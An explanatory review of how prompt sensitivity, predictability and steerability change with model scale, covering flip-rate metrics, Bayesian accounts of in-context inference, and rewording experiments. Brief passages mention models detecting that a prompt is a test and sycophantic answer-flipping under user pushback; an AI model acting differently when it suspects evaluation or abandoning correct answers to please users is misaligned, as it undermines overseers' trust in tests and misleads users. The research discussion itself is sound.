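# Prompt sensitivity, predictability and steerability as language models scale

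## What prompt sensitivity, predictability and steerability mean

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its prompt is everything it receives before it answers, including the user's question and any developer instructions, worked examples and attached documents. Two prompts with the same meaning can produce different answers from the same model, and people disagree about whether this problem gets worse as models grow. Some think larger models infer more from a prompt, so small details affect their answers more and their behaviour becomes harder to predict and control. Others expect larger models to be more consistent because they are better at ignoring irrelevant details.

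Part of the disagreement is about what "sensitive" means. The word covers both the fault of answering worse because of a stray space in the prompt and the ability to use a relevant fact on the fortieth page of a contract.

### How a prompt becomes an answer

The model cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Those numbers pass through many layers of arithmetic. The adjustable values in that arithmetic are the model's parameters, and a model's size usually means how many parameters it has. The result is a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

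This procedure does not separate the task from the way it is presented. Replacing a colon with a dash changes the input numbers, just as changing a fact does, so it shifts the probabilities at least a little. The most probable answer usually stays the same, but when two answers are almost equally probable, a small shift may be enough to swap them. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found some support for this when they put meaningless made-up words in front of test questions. A model's answers tended to shift more on questions where it had initially been unsure. The correlation was modest, at 0.21, and a model's initial uncertainty barely predicted whether its answers would get better or worse.

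Training sets a model's parameters in stages. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the core of modern AI as training a predictor on a very large body of text, with most other methods serving to harness the result. A model that has been through only this stage is a base model. It continues text, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with five more questions in the same style. An instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow instructions and hold conversations. Much of that training now uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. Two models with the same parameter count can therefore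 respond very differently to the same prompt.

### Size, capability and generation

The difference between a model from 2023 and one from 2026 can't be attributed to scale alone, because size is only one of the things that changed. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on a set of 152 mathematics problems, and some newer models were more accurate than older ones of the same size or larger. Meta's Llama-3 8B, which has eight billion parameters, got 30% right, while its successor at the same size, Llama-3.1 8B, got 49%. Alibaba's Qwen-3 4B got about 90%, against 75% for the older Qwen-2.5 7B, which has nearly twice as many parameters.

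The gains came from better data and better methods. Researchers measure such gains by how much less compute (calculation spent on training) a developer needs to reach the same capability, which is how Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of each year's public data and public model designs, from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. The training runs were tiny and scored on fairly easy tests, so the exact ratio may not hold for the largest models. Still, if this year's model is steadier than last year's, its size may have contributed little.

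The fairest way to test the effect of size is to compare models in the same family, which one developer trained in a similar way at different sizes. Faghih and colleagues, for instance, tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. *Who Flips?* (2026) measured how often models abandon correct answers when they meet counterarguments. It found that larger models in a family can do so steadily less often, but that this pattern does not hold across families.

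Even comparing models within one family only approximately isolates the effect of size. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, compared a one-billion-parameter Llama with an eight-billion-parameter one, but the two belong to different releases (3.2 and 3.1). Sadrieh also retrained all the parameters of the small model, but trained only a small set of added parameters for the large one. A difference between the two models could come from size, release or training method.

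### Four properties that can come apart

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's output changes in response to prompt changes that preserve meaning, leaving the task and the right answer the same. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) gives changes in wording or template and minor spelling errors as typical cases. Lower sensitivity is better, other things being equal.

Cue responsiveness is how much the output changes with details that do carry information, whether or not the user meant them to count. Lower responsiveness is not always better. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates two ways a model may change its answer when a user objects. A model that was right may give way although the user has offered no new information, or a model that was wrong may correct itself because the user has supplied evidence. As the paper's title indicates, training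 that suppresses the first can impair the second, so a developer who rewards only steadiness may end up with a model that keeps wrong answers despite the evidence.

Predictability is how well someone can foresee what a model will do with a given prompt, so it depends on the person as well as the model. A model that switches to French whenever the prompt contains a French sentence is highly responsive to that cue, but anyone who knows the rule can predict the switch. A model may also be unpredictable while giving the same answer to every rewording of a prompt, if nobody expected that answer.

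Steerability is how reliably a person can bring a model to a chosen behaviour without unwanted side effects. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, point out that a user's disappointment can have two sources. They write it as a sum:

(best possible output − output the user got) = (best possible output − best output the model can produce) + (best output the model can produce − output the user got)

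The first term on the right reflects a limit of the model's capability. The second is what they call the steerability gap, where the model could have produced something better but the user failed to get it. It is hard to tell how much each term contributes, since nobody has a list of everything a model could produce. They therefore sample an output from the model and ask people to make the same model reproduce it, which ensures that the model can produce the goal.

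*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) treats a request to rewrite a text as a move in a space whose axes are measurable attributes, such as reading difficulty, formality and length. Steering error is the distance between the point the user asked for and the point the model reached. The paper splits this error into two parts. One lies along the requested direction and shows whether the model did too much or too little. The other is at right angles to that direction and represents side effects. If a user asks for a text that is harder to read and gets one that is slightly harder and twice as long, the doubled length is a side effect. A test that checked only whether the text had become harder would count the rewrite as a success.

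A program that answers "C" to every prompt shows how far these properties can diverge. Its prompt sensitivity is zero and anyone can predict its output, but it is useless because no instruction or evidence will change its answer. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) guards against a milder version of this problem by reporting task performance alongside agreement, since a model that has collapsed onto a single label gives answers that agree perfectly. By Vafa and colleagues' definition, the program is even perfectly steerable, because the user always gets the best output it can produce. They therefore insist on also measuring what a model can produce.

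### Measuring instability

One common measure of prompt sensitivity is spread, the best accuracy minus the worst over a set of equivalent prompts. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, used it to measure the effect of formatting changes such as separators, capitalization and spacing. They sampled ten formats for each task. Testing more formats could widen the spread but not narrow it, so their figures are lower bounds, and spreads from studies with different numbers of prompts are not directly comparable.

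Spread also depends on just two prompts, so one unusual wording can determine it. For this reason, *Flip-Flop Consistency* instead reports the standard deviation, which measures how far the scores typically lie from their average. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) also reports a standard deviation, calculated from a model's accuracy under each wording.

Both measures start from a total over the whole test, so a question lost under one wording can cancel a question gained. The flip rate avoids this by measuring the share of questions whose result changes, but its definition varies. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of models that answer yes-or-no questions about medical images, counts a flip if even one paraphrase changes the answer. Faghih and colleagues report several versions. Up to 23% of questions differed when they compared the result on the original wording with the majority result over all wordings,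 and up to 47% when they checked whether any two wordings disagreed. Overall accuracy typically moved by no more than 5%.

In an invented example, two models take the same test of 100 questions in four equivalent wordings, and then a user asks each model many times to reply in French.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the four wordings | 60, 70, 50, 60% | 90, 91, 89, 90% |
| Spread | 20 points | 2 points |
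| Standard deviation | about 7 points | about 0.7 points |
| Flip rate (any change between right and wrong) | at least 20% | 8% |
| Replies in French when asked | 55% | 98% |

B can have both a spread of 2 points and a flip rate of 8%. For example, 86 questions could be right under every wording and six wrong under every wording. If four, five, three and four of the remaining eight were right under the successive wordings, the scores would be 90, 91, 89 and 90. For A, the fall from 70 to 50 means that at least 20 questions changed, and the number could be much higher. The flip rate in the table can never be smaller than the spread, which is a special case of an inequality that Sadrieh states for scores of any kind.

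Sadrieh uses the difference between the two to measure what share of instability a best-versus-worst comparison misses. For B, that share is 1 − 2/8, or 75%. The average across the models and tests in the thesis was 54%, and on two of the tests it exceeded 70%, so B is not far-fetched. High accuracy doesn't guarantee stability either. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) tested many prompts on Llama 3 70B and found that prompts with similar accuracy could have very different flip rates.

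So B is steadier than A on average, still unsteady on single questions, and easier to steer. Which of these matters depends on the user. A company that runs the whole test every night will hardly notice a 2-point change, but a person with one question can't tell whether it is among the eight. B's test scores don't guarantee that it will comply with a request for French, which the bottom row of the table shows separately. A model with the same scores might comply only half the time.

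Comparing flip rates requires care when models differ in accuracy, as larger and smaller ones generally do. Over four wordings, B gives about 40 wrong answers per 100 questions. A question can flip between right and wrong only if at least one of its answers is wrong, so B's flip rate could not exceed about 40%. A makes enough mistakes that every question could flip. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) applies this kind of ceiling to tests that reorder multiple-choice options. A very weak model can also look steady, because a question it always gets wrong never flips. Sadrieh therefore also reports instability on only the questions that a model gets right under at least one wording.

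The same prompt can also produce different answers by chance, because many models pick their tokens partly at random. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* found that reordering the options changed the answer of a closed model (one available only through its developer's service) about as often as asking again in the same order. With a raw flip rate, all of those changes would have looked like effects of the reordering. Zhang and colleagues estimate how much change repetition alone would produce and subtract it. The method of scoring answers can also add instability that doesn't come from the model.

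### The claim in testable form

If scale makes models harder to control, the effect should appear within model families whose members differ in size but are trained as similarly as possible. Larger models should have higher flip rates under meaning-preserving changes, after adjusting for accuracy and chance. Incidental details planted in a prompt should shift their output more. People should be worse at predicting their answers, and attempts to steer them should miss the target by more or cause more side effects.

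Evidence against it would be fewer flips, less response to details that should not matter, better forecasts, and outputs closer to what was requested. Comparing an old small model with a new large one would give weak evidence either way.

The results could well support part of the claim and contradict another part. For example, larger models might change their answers less when a prompt is reworded but respond more to meaningful cues. That would fit the idea that they infer more from a prompt, perhaps because they treat each detail as evidence about what the writer wants, but it would contradict the idea that any small change disrupts their answers. Whether such models were harder to control would depend on whether people could predict which cues the models would act on, and whether an explicit instruction could override the unwanted ones.

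## The argument that better interpretation makes a model harder to control

*impressions from base gpt 4*, a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, contains a detailed account of a more capable model becoming harder to control. A user had asked what the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4 was like. First-hand reports were rare because OpenAI gave access selectively. janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models, replied by comparing it with the base model behind GPT-3.5.

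### What users of base GPT-4 reported

Janus worked mainly with Loom, an interface that generates several continuations of a text at once. The user picks one, extends it and picks again. With earlier base models, janus could steer a text to almost any outcome just by choosing among continuations. With base GPT-4 this sometimes failed, even for outcomes that janus thought the model could produce.

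Small changes to the prompt also made a bigger difference to how capable base GPT-4 seemed than they had with earlier models. When a text was partly incoherent, earlier models would carry on, often by turning its contradictions into a surreal story. Base GPT-4 tended to go off course or end the text unless something in it explained the flaw. Given a few paragraphs of janus's careful writing, it produced continuations that showed it had picked up a good deal about janus. With less text, its guesses drifted towards a more typical member of the same social circles, but those errors mostly disappeared when it had more to work from.

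Yet once a prompt pointed to one interpretation, adding text that superficially contradicted it often did not change the direction of the output. When janus reread the prompt, the model's interpretation often seemed right. Janus concluded that the model was harder to direct, but mainly for someone making little effort, and that with more effort few coherent targets would be out of reach.

Another forum member, gwern, replied that all this fits a model with sharper expectations about text. Knowing who wrote a document, when, for whom and why makes its next word easier to predict. A better predictor would infer more of this from each detail in the prompt, including details the user had not noticed or did not mean to include. It would also settle on an interpretation early. Gwern compared this to an ideal gambler with good prior information, who starts betting after what looks to others like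 far too little evidence.

These are experienced users' impressions, and neither user measured anything. Janus had explored the model deeply in open-ended sessions only twice, and was still waiting for OpenAI's permission to share its outputs. Size may not explain the difference, since gwern's explanation includes more, and possibly cleaner, training data.

### A prompt as evidence about where it came from

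In janus's wider theory, a base model is a simulator. According to *preface to simulacra and simulation selections from the work*, which introduces a collection of janus's writing, the input text sets the conditions of a simulation, and the model predicts how the writing of that text might have continued. On this view, a prompt works like the opening of a document.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, developed a similar view into a proposal for using predictive models safely. They compare a model's training data to the output of a camera that records only the text people put on the internet and developers then collected. To predict that text well, a model has to infer the world behind it. A prompt acts as one more recording, so the model infers which states of the world most probably produced it and continues the text accordingly.

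It follows that a user can supply observations but not facts. Typing "New York Times" above an article makes the prompt resemble every document that carries those words, including parodies. The user has no way outside the text to certify that this article is real.

Better knowledge can also lead a model to a different conclusion. The paper gives the example of a prompt saying that its lead author, Evan Hubinger, has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about Hubinger might infer that he had moved home to be near family. A model with more information would rule this out, because Hubinger grew up in the Bay Area, and might infer that there had been an earthquake. The second conclusion is stranger, and a user who didn't know where Hubinger grew up would not expect it.

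In one real example, such a shift took only three words. The researchers gave a version of GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution exists. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the heading, naming a research group that works on the problem, the model wrote the opening of a report that claimed to present a full solution. Each result was a single sample, so the example is only an illustration. The researchers, who study prompting for a living, had previously used a future date as the added cue, but they dropped that version when further investigation left them unsure that the date had any effect.

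Hubinger and colleagues recommend adding evidence to an ambiguous prompt. For example, a supposed textbook on AI alignment looks less like an April Fools' joke if the prompt also shows the post on several other dates and includes technical reviews of it. They warn that a very improbable prompt can lead a model to an improbable explanation. A complete solution to alignment appearing today would be so surprising that a model might attribute it to a deceptive superintelligence and continue the text accordingly. They still expect people to be able to steer strong predictors towards many different ends, because how well a model predicts does not determine what it predicts.

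### The inference as arithmetic

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave a mathematical version of this idea. They wanted to explain why a base model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", a similar line about Gandhi and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 continues with "Polish", although nobody trained it to learn from examples. Their explanation is that each training document has a hidden "concept" behind it. A short biography, for instance, usually moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Predicting the document well requires inferring its concept, and the same inference works on a prompt. The probability of an output is then an average over all the concepts that might lie behind the prompt:

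p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The last factor, the probability of each concept given the prompt, follows Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. When only two readings of a prompt are possible, the theorem says:

odds after a cue = odds before the cue × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the cue under one reading divided by its probability under the other. A cue with a ratio of 1 carries no information. The ratios of independent cues multiply, so consistent evidence builds up quickly. Xie and colleagues proved that, in their setting, the probability of every wrong concept shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate, as long as each example carries enough information to outweigh the confusion caused by the unnatural joins between examples. The claim is that a model's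 outputs change as if it did this calculation, even if it doesn't do so explicitly.

An invented example illustrates the argument about scale. A user pastes in some notes and wants a factual summary, but the prompt could equally well be a request for a sales pitch. The notes contain an enthusiastic adjective. A small model treats the adjective as 1.2 times as likely to appear in a request for a pitch as in a request for a summary. A large model, which captures more about how people write such requests, treats it as 4 times as likely. Cues for a summary, such as a sentence naming the readers, have the same ratios in its favor. A stray blank line is not evidence for either reading, but the small model gives it a ratio of 1.5, while the large model correctly gives it a ratio of 1.

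| What the prompt contains | Probability of the intended reading, small model | Probability of the intended reading, large model |
|---|---|---|
| No cues | 50% | 50% |
| One adverse cue | 45% | 20% |
| Three supporting cues | 63% | 98% |
| Three supporting cues and one adverse cue | 59% | 94% |
| One blank line that happens to favour the intended reading | 60% | 50% |
| Three supporting cues and two blank lines that happen to favour the other reading | 43% | 98% |

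The enthusiastic adjective harms the output far more with the large model, which is the sensitivity janus described. But the large model also gives the user more control, because three consistent cues make the intended reading almost certain, and one slip then has little effect.

The last row may explain why the large model seems harder to steer. In the small model, two blank lines are enough to cancel three real cues, so a patient user can redirect its text with meaningless changes. The same blank lines don't shift the large model's output. Janus made much the same point about Loom, where stringing small nudges together no longer worked with base GPT-4 because it had less noise. The same model can therefore seem more sensitive to changes that carry information and more rigid in response to those that don't.

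The example also shows why the argument is hard to test. If the models sample their outputs from these probabilities, the adverse cue produces a sales pitch 55% of the time with the small model and 80% with the large one. If they always give the most probable output, both switch to a sales pitch, and a count of flipped answers shows no difference between them. A fair test needs to use many prompts with different starting odds or measure the probabilities directly.

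### Whether a sharper reader is less predictable

A user who knew that the adjective had a ratio of 4 in the large model could predict the sales pitch and remove the word. The pitch surprises users who think the adjective is merely decorative.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* that a system that updates its beliefs coherently is easier to understand and predict for anyone with a similar picture of the world. They say this should make the system easier to steer and complex goals easier to convey. But they also say that such a system can infer more from subtle cues, which makes it harder to keep information from it, including the fact that a prompt is a test.

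Which conclusion is right depends on whether people and models agree about which details are informative. Sharper inference helps the user when they agree, but if a model has picked up a real regularity that the user has never noticed, as in the example of Hubinger's move, sharper inference makes the output more surprising even though it is sound. A larger model could move towards human judgement on ordinary cues and away from it on obscure ones, so an average over ordinary prompts might miss the problem.

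### How closely real models follow the theory

Xie and colleagues' theorem assumes that a model has learned its training distribution exactly and that the concept behind the prompt occurs in that distribution. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) cautions that such a result does not prove that arbitrary prompts in ordinary language trigger Bayesian inference.

Xie and colleagues also trained small models on artificial documents generated from five concepts. In the setting with the smallest vocabulary, accuracy on prompts with 64 examples rose from 60% with 4 layers to 81% with 12 and 85% with 16. The 12- and 16-layer models predicted ordinary documents equally well, so the extra size seems to have helped specifically with inference from the prompt. An older type of network reached 96% with fewer parameters than any of these, so size was not the only thing that mattered. Other results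 fit the ideal less well. Reordering the same four examples changed the 4-layer model's accuracy by 10 to 40 points, although in the simplified theory the evidence from separate examples multiplies, so order should hardly matter. The models also failed on concepts that had not appeared in training.

Imran and colleagues tested larger models on ordinary language. They gave base models from five families short texts in which a speaker names, for example, a favourite author. They compared the probabilities of "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" before and after adding a cue, such as the speaker's liking for "social observers". They also measured the probability each model assigned to the cue when the text already named one author or the other. From this they calculated the model's own likelihood ratio, and so the change that Bayes' theorem required. Over 6,460 comparisons, the correlation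 between required and actual changes rose with model size in nearly every case. It rose from 0.51 for the Pythia model with 0.2 billion parameters to 0.68 for the one with 12 billion, and from 0.66 for the Llama model with 1 billion to 0.74 for the one with 8 billion.

This supports the idea that larger models weigh evidence more consistently, but every model updated much less than its own likelihood ratios required. On a logarithmic scale, the 1-billion-parameter Llama made 38% of the required change on average and the 8-billion-parameter one 46%. This is a small difference. If those averages held for a single cue with a ratio of 4 against the intended reading, the probability of that reading would fall from 50% to 37% in the smaller model and 35% in the larger one, while Bayes' theorem gives 20%. The study compares each model with its own likelihood ratios, so it does not show whether larger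 models assign more extreme ratios to the same cue, as the invented example assumes. The results cover only base models with up to 14 billion parameters.

There is some evidence that models can distinguish informative details from uninformative ones. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with labelled examples whose labels had no meaning of their own and served only as evidence. As evidence accumulated, the models became less uncertain and their internal numbers shifted in a consistent direction. This still happened when the researchers changed the label words but kept the evidence. There was little or no movement when they shuffled the labels, or when they removed the evidence but kept the format. One model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, failed to track the evidence even in the main test.

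A model can also respond to a cue but get its meaning wrong. Hubinger and colleagues asked an earlier version of GPT-3.5 whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. The model often accepted an article dated before 2022 and rejected the same article with a later date, which is reasonable for a model with no training text from the future. But it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also missed obvious signs of forgery, such as snow in New York in July. People could not have predicted this pattern by asking what a careful reader would infer.

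The argument also assumes that a model acts on whatever its interpretation supports. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that this often fails. They measured how likely a model was to give various answers to a problem, then showed it an answer supplied by a tool or a user. The result followed a simple rule:

log odds after = w × log odds before + effect of the new evidence

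For an ideal Bayesian reasoner, w is 1. On arithmetic problems it was between 0.20 and 0.65 in every model they tested, so outside information weakened the preferences a model already had. With w at 0.4, for example, odds of 9 to 1 for an answer shrink to about 2.4 to 1 before the new evidence is counted. This is the opposite of the stubbornness janus described, though a calculator's answer is a very different cue from a contradictory line in a story.

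Kawada and Kellis also asked models to check the supplied answers. On a set of logic problems, models that had correctly rejected an answer still went on to use it 93 to 100% of the time. A model may therefore recognize that a detail is worthless and still follow it. Across twelve models from four families, parameter count did not determine how a model weighed the evidence, and models of the same size differed.

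Some of the shortfall depends on whether a model can reason in writing before it answers. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, had models classify invented proteins from simulated measurements, with every relevant probability stated in the prompt. Without written reasoning, all five models drifted far from the correct probabilities after a few measurements. Three of them had a reasoning mode and came close to the correct probabilities when it was switched on, so the improvement did not require a larger model. But the task listed the possible explanations and asked for their probabilities, whereas a user who leaves an enthusiastic adjective in some notes has not asked the model to consider what it implies.

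### What further training changes

Gwern expected the released version of GPT-4 to behave differently from the base model because OpenAI had trained it further on human ratings of its answers. In gwern's view, such training largely removes individuality from the output and fixes the identity of the speaker, so clues about who wrote the prompt stop mattering. If this is right, the sensitivity janus described is weak evidence about the chatbots most people use.

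The training could also leave part of the sensitivity in place. Even if an instruction-tuned model knows that a helpful assistant is speaking, it still has to infer from the prompt what the user wants. It might rely less on clues about the author but as much or more on clues about the task, which could lead it to over-read stray instructions. The model that changed its answer when Hubinger and colleagues added "ARC Technical Report" had already been trained on human feedback. They consider it plausible that many such models still work as predictors, with the extra training acting as one more condition on what they predict, but they are unsure.

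### The rival account: probable and improbable text

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, offer a simpler explanation for prompt sensitivity. Models learn by predicting words in internet text, so they should do better when the task, the input and the correct answer are all common in such text, even if the task doesn't depend on likelihood. On this account, rewording a prompt can change the answer because one phrasing is rarer than another, even if the change carries no information about the user.

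To test this, they gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tasks with fixed rules and a single right answer. One was to decode a cipher that shifts each letter of the alphabet by 13 places, which people often use online to hide spoilers. GPT-4 got 51% right when the hidden message was a natural sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When it had to reverse the order of a jumbled list of words, it got 97% right for natural sentences and 53% for improbable ones. The models also had trouble with rare versions of a task, such as a cipher that shifts letters by 12 places. GPT-4 decoded one such message, about something not being planned from the beginning, as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

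The explanation also uses Bayes' theorem, but it attributes the problem to the equivalent of the starting odds in the invented example. A model should favour outputs that are probable to begin with and that fit the input. With a cipher, only one output fits, so how common that output is should not matter. But if the model judges the fit imperfectly, several outputs remain plausible, and the model tends to produce the most common one. The problem is worst when the likelihood ratios are weak, so a better model should suffer less from it because it judges the fit more accurately.

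Greater capability does not seem to remove the effect entirely. When asked to write text in the 13-place cipher, GPT-4 scored 21% on natural sentences and 11% on less probable ones, while GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference. A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. The model did substantially better than its predecessors on many of the tests but showed the same kinds of effects.

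McCoy and colleagues chose tasks because models make mistakes on them, so their figures show which cases are harder but are weak evidence of how often an ordinary prompt fails. Their analysis also leaves out instruction tuning, which can change how a model responds to unusual requests.

### Predictions that separate the accounts

The two accounts can both be true, and they agree that a better model should be less disturbed by most rewordings. They differ on other changes:

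| Change to the prompt | If larger models infer more from cues | If models respond to how common the text is |
|---|---|---|
| Different wording, equally common, same meaning | Larger models change their answers less | Little effect at any size |
| Rarer wording, same meaning | Larger models change their answers less | Accuracy falls, though by less in better models |
| A small detail that carries information | Larger models change their answers more | The effect depends on how common the new text is |
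| Several consistent details about the goal | Larger models gain more | A gain if they make the right answer more probable |

If larger models changed their answers more often even when the new wording was just as common and carried no information, that would count against both accounts.

Another test is to ask people to predict the model's answers. If the surprises come from cues that people overlook, forecasters should do worst on prompts with informative details they had dismissed as irrelevant, and improve once someone points those details out. Stating the goal explicitly in the prompt should also correct most of the unexpected answers. If forecasters still fail when they know about every cue, or if clear instructions do not help, the difficulty must come from something other than good interpretation.

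## Experiments that reword or reformat a prompt across model sizes

The most direct test of the claim is to ask models of several sizes the same questions in several equivalent forms and measure how much their answers change. Researchers have run versions of this test since GPT-3, and the early results left it unclear whether larger models' answers changed less.

### Early results

In an early experiment suggested by Adam Shimi, EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, tested whether larger models can handle a wider variety of prompts. It tried a range of prompts for classifying film reviews as positive or negative, each containing a few worked examples. The table lists OpenAI's GPT-3 models and EleutherAI's own GPT-Neo models, from smaller to larger within each family.

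| Model | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 ada | 51.9% | 3.7 points |
| GPT-3 babbage | 69.4% | 8.4 points |
| GPT-3 curie | 67.4% | 8.1 points |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 63.0% | 5.2 points |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 56.5% | 6.8 points |

Variation generally rose with accuracy. A bad prompt could barely lower ada's accuracy, which was already close to chance, so this pattern doesn't mean that better models are more fragile. Accuracy didn't rise steadily with size either, so the trial provides little evidence about scale. The most surprising result was that how well a prompt worked on one model was almost uncorrelated with how well it worked on another.

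Sclar and colleagues searched for good and bad prompts more systematically with a tool called FormatSpread, which uses a small grammar to generate layouts that a person might choose. Testing every layout on every question would take a lot of compute, so the tool tries layouts on small batches of questions. It estimates each layout's accuracy, tracks how uncertain that estimate is, and runs more tests on layouts that have a good chance of being the best. It then searches for the worst layout in the same way.

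Across 53 tasks, the median spread in accuracy between prompt layouts was 7.5 points, and in one case it reached 76 points with the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every Llama-2 setting, from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Layout could also change which model scored higher. If either the 13B or the 70B model led by at least two points under one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points under a different layout.

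These results show that a larger model can still be sensitive, but not that size makes no difference. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao and colleagues, 2024) found that sensitivity rose slightly with model size. Sadrieh reports that the standard deviation across prompts rose from 0.133 for the 7B version of Llama-2-chat to 0.156 for the 70B version, although average performance also improved. The 70B model scored 9.4% on its worst prompt, about 45 points below its score on its best.

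Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, objected to measuring sensitivity by accuracy at all. A model that always gives the same wrong answer and one that gives a different wrong answer to every rewording both score zero each time. Their index ignores whether answers are correct. It takes the answer a model gave to one prompt and asks how probable the same answer would have been under an equivalent prompt:

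sensitivity = average over pairs of prompts of |log(P(answer | other prompt) / P(answer | original prompt))| ÷ number of tokens in the answer

A value of 0.7 means that switching prompts typically doubles or halves the probability of each token. The index therefore measures changes in confidence even when the answer stays the same. Chatterjee and colleagues concluded that adding parameters does not necessarily reduce sensitivity.

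### Changes behind an unchanged answer

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a clearer pattern in a much larger comparison, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. They tested 50 open models with up to 72 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, presenting each question in five nearly identical templates. The original had "Answers:" above the options. The other four put the labels in capitals, used double colons, did both, or wrote "A)" instead of "A." before an option.

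Their method breaks down a model's score for the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words, which they call interactions. In their example, "He is a green hand", the phrase "green hand" means a beginner. Neither word suggests this alone, so the effect belongs to the pair. To measure it, the researchers replace words with a placeholder and record how the score changes. The score, v, is the log odds of the correct answer. With every other word hidden, the interaction is:

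I(green, hand) = v(both words) − v(green only) − v(hand only) + v(neither word)

In an invented example, the score is −2 with neither word, −1.8 with "green", −1.9 with "hand" and 1.5 with both. The interaction is then 1.5 + 1.8 + 1.9 − 2 = 3.2. The two words together raise the score by 3.5, and nearly all of that increase comes from their combination.

The same adding and subtracting works for larger sets of words. The method also allows for "or" interactions, in which any one of several words is enough, as with "terrible" and "awful" in a bad review. The contributions add up exactly to the model's score, but they would for any function, so this doesn't prove that the model works through such combinations internally. Stronger evidence is that the largest 3 to 5% of interactions nearly reproduce the score by themselves. The method takes a lot of compute, because a question with 13 words,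 counting its options, has 8,192 masked versions.

Qin and colleagues then compare each important interaction under two templates, after scaling the values so that models can be compared:

change = |I₁ − I₂| ÷ ((|I₁| + |I₂|) / 2)

An unchanged interaction scores 0, one that doubles scores about 0.67, and one that switches between favouring and opposing the answer scores 2. One question asked which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" only moved the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" from 0.62 to 0.61. But the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model switched from the right answer to a wrong one.

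The models' scores, averaged over questions and pairs of templates, ranged from 1.27 for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 72B to 1.75 for the base version of Mistral 7B. When the answer changed, about half of the important interactions had reversed, and fewer than 7% had stayed roughly the same. Even when the answer did not change, most of these interactions had reversed, more than doubled or fallen by more than half.

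This makes models look less stable than they are in use. Interactions can cancel out, and a reversal counts as 2 even if the new value is close to zero, as in the eggs example. But the measure partly reflects what users see, since models with higher scores gave consistent answers less often.

The researchers compared three to seven model sizes in each of six series: the base and chat versions of Llama-2, and instruction-tuned Qwen2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and OLMo-2. Within the series, sensitivity fell as model size increased. The pattern also held on a second set of multiple-choice questions, and on open-ended tasks where the researchers paraphrased the prompt or reordered its instructions. This is good evidence against the idea that larger models are more sensitive to irrelevant wording.

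However, the improvement depended on how many words an interaction involved. Interactions involving up to a third of the words were the most stable to begin with and improved most with size. Those involving more than two thirds of the words were about as unstable in large models as in small ones. A larger model may therefore respond more consistently to a short phrase without becoming much more consistent in how it combines all the conditions in a question.

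### Instruction tuning, examples and architecture

Larger model size was one of four factors that reduced sensitivity in these tests. Adding worked examples to the prompt also reduced it, and for most models the first example made the biggest difference. Chatterjee and colleagues, using their index, also found that even one example almost always reduced sensitivity considerably. An example shows what the template is for, so the model may have less to infer from the punctuation.

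Sensitivity also varied with architecture. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parts, called experts. Qin and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models were generally more sensitive than dense models, even when both used a similar number of parameters per token. They suggest that a small change in the template may send the same text to different experts. Total parameter count can therefore be misleading when a larger model also has a different architecture.

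In the interaction tests, almost every instruction-tuned model was less sensitive than its base version, but Chatterjee and colleagues found mixed effects from instruction tuning. The table gives their scores on Alpaca, a set of open-ended requests. Lower scores mean less sensitivity.

| Model | New template, base | New template, tuned | Paraphrase, base | Paraphrase, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
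| Llama-2 7B | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
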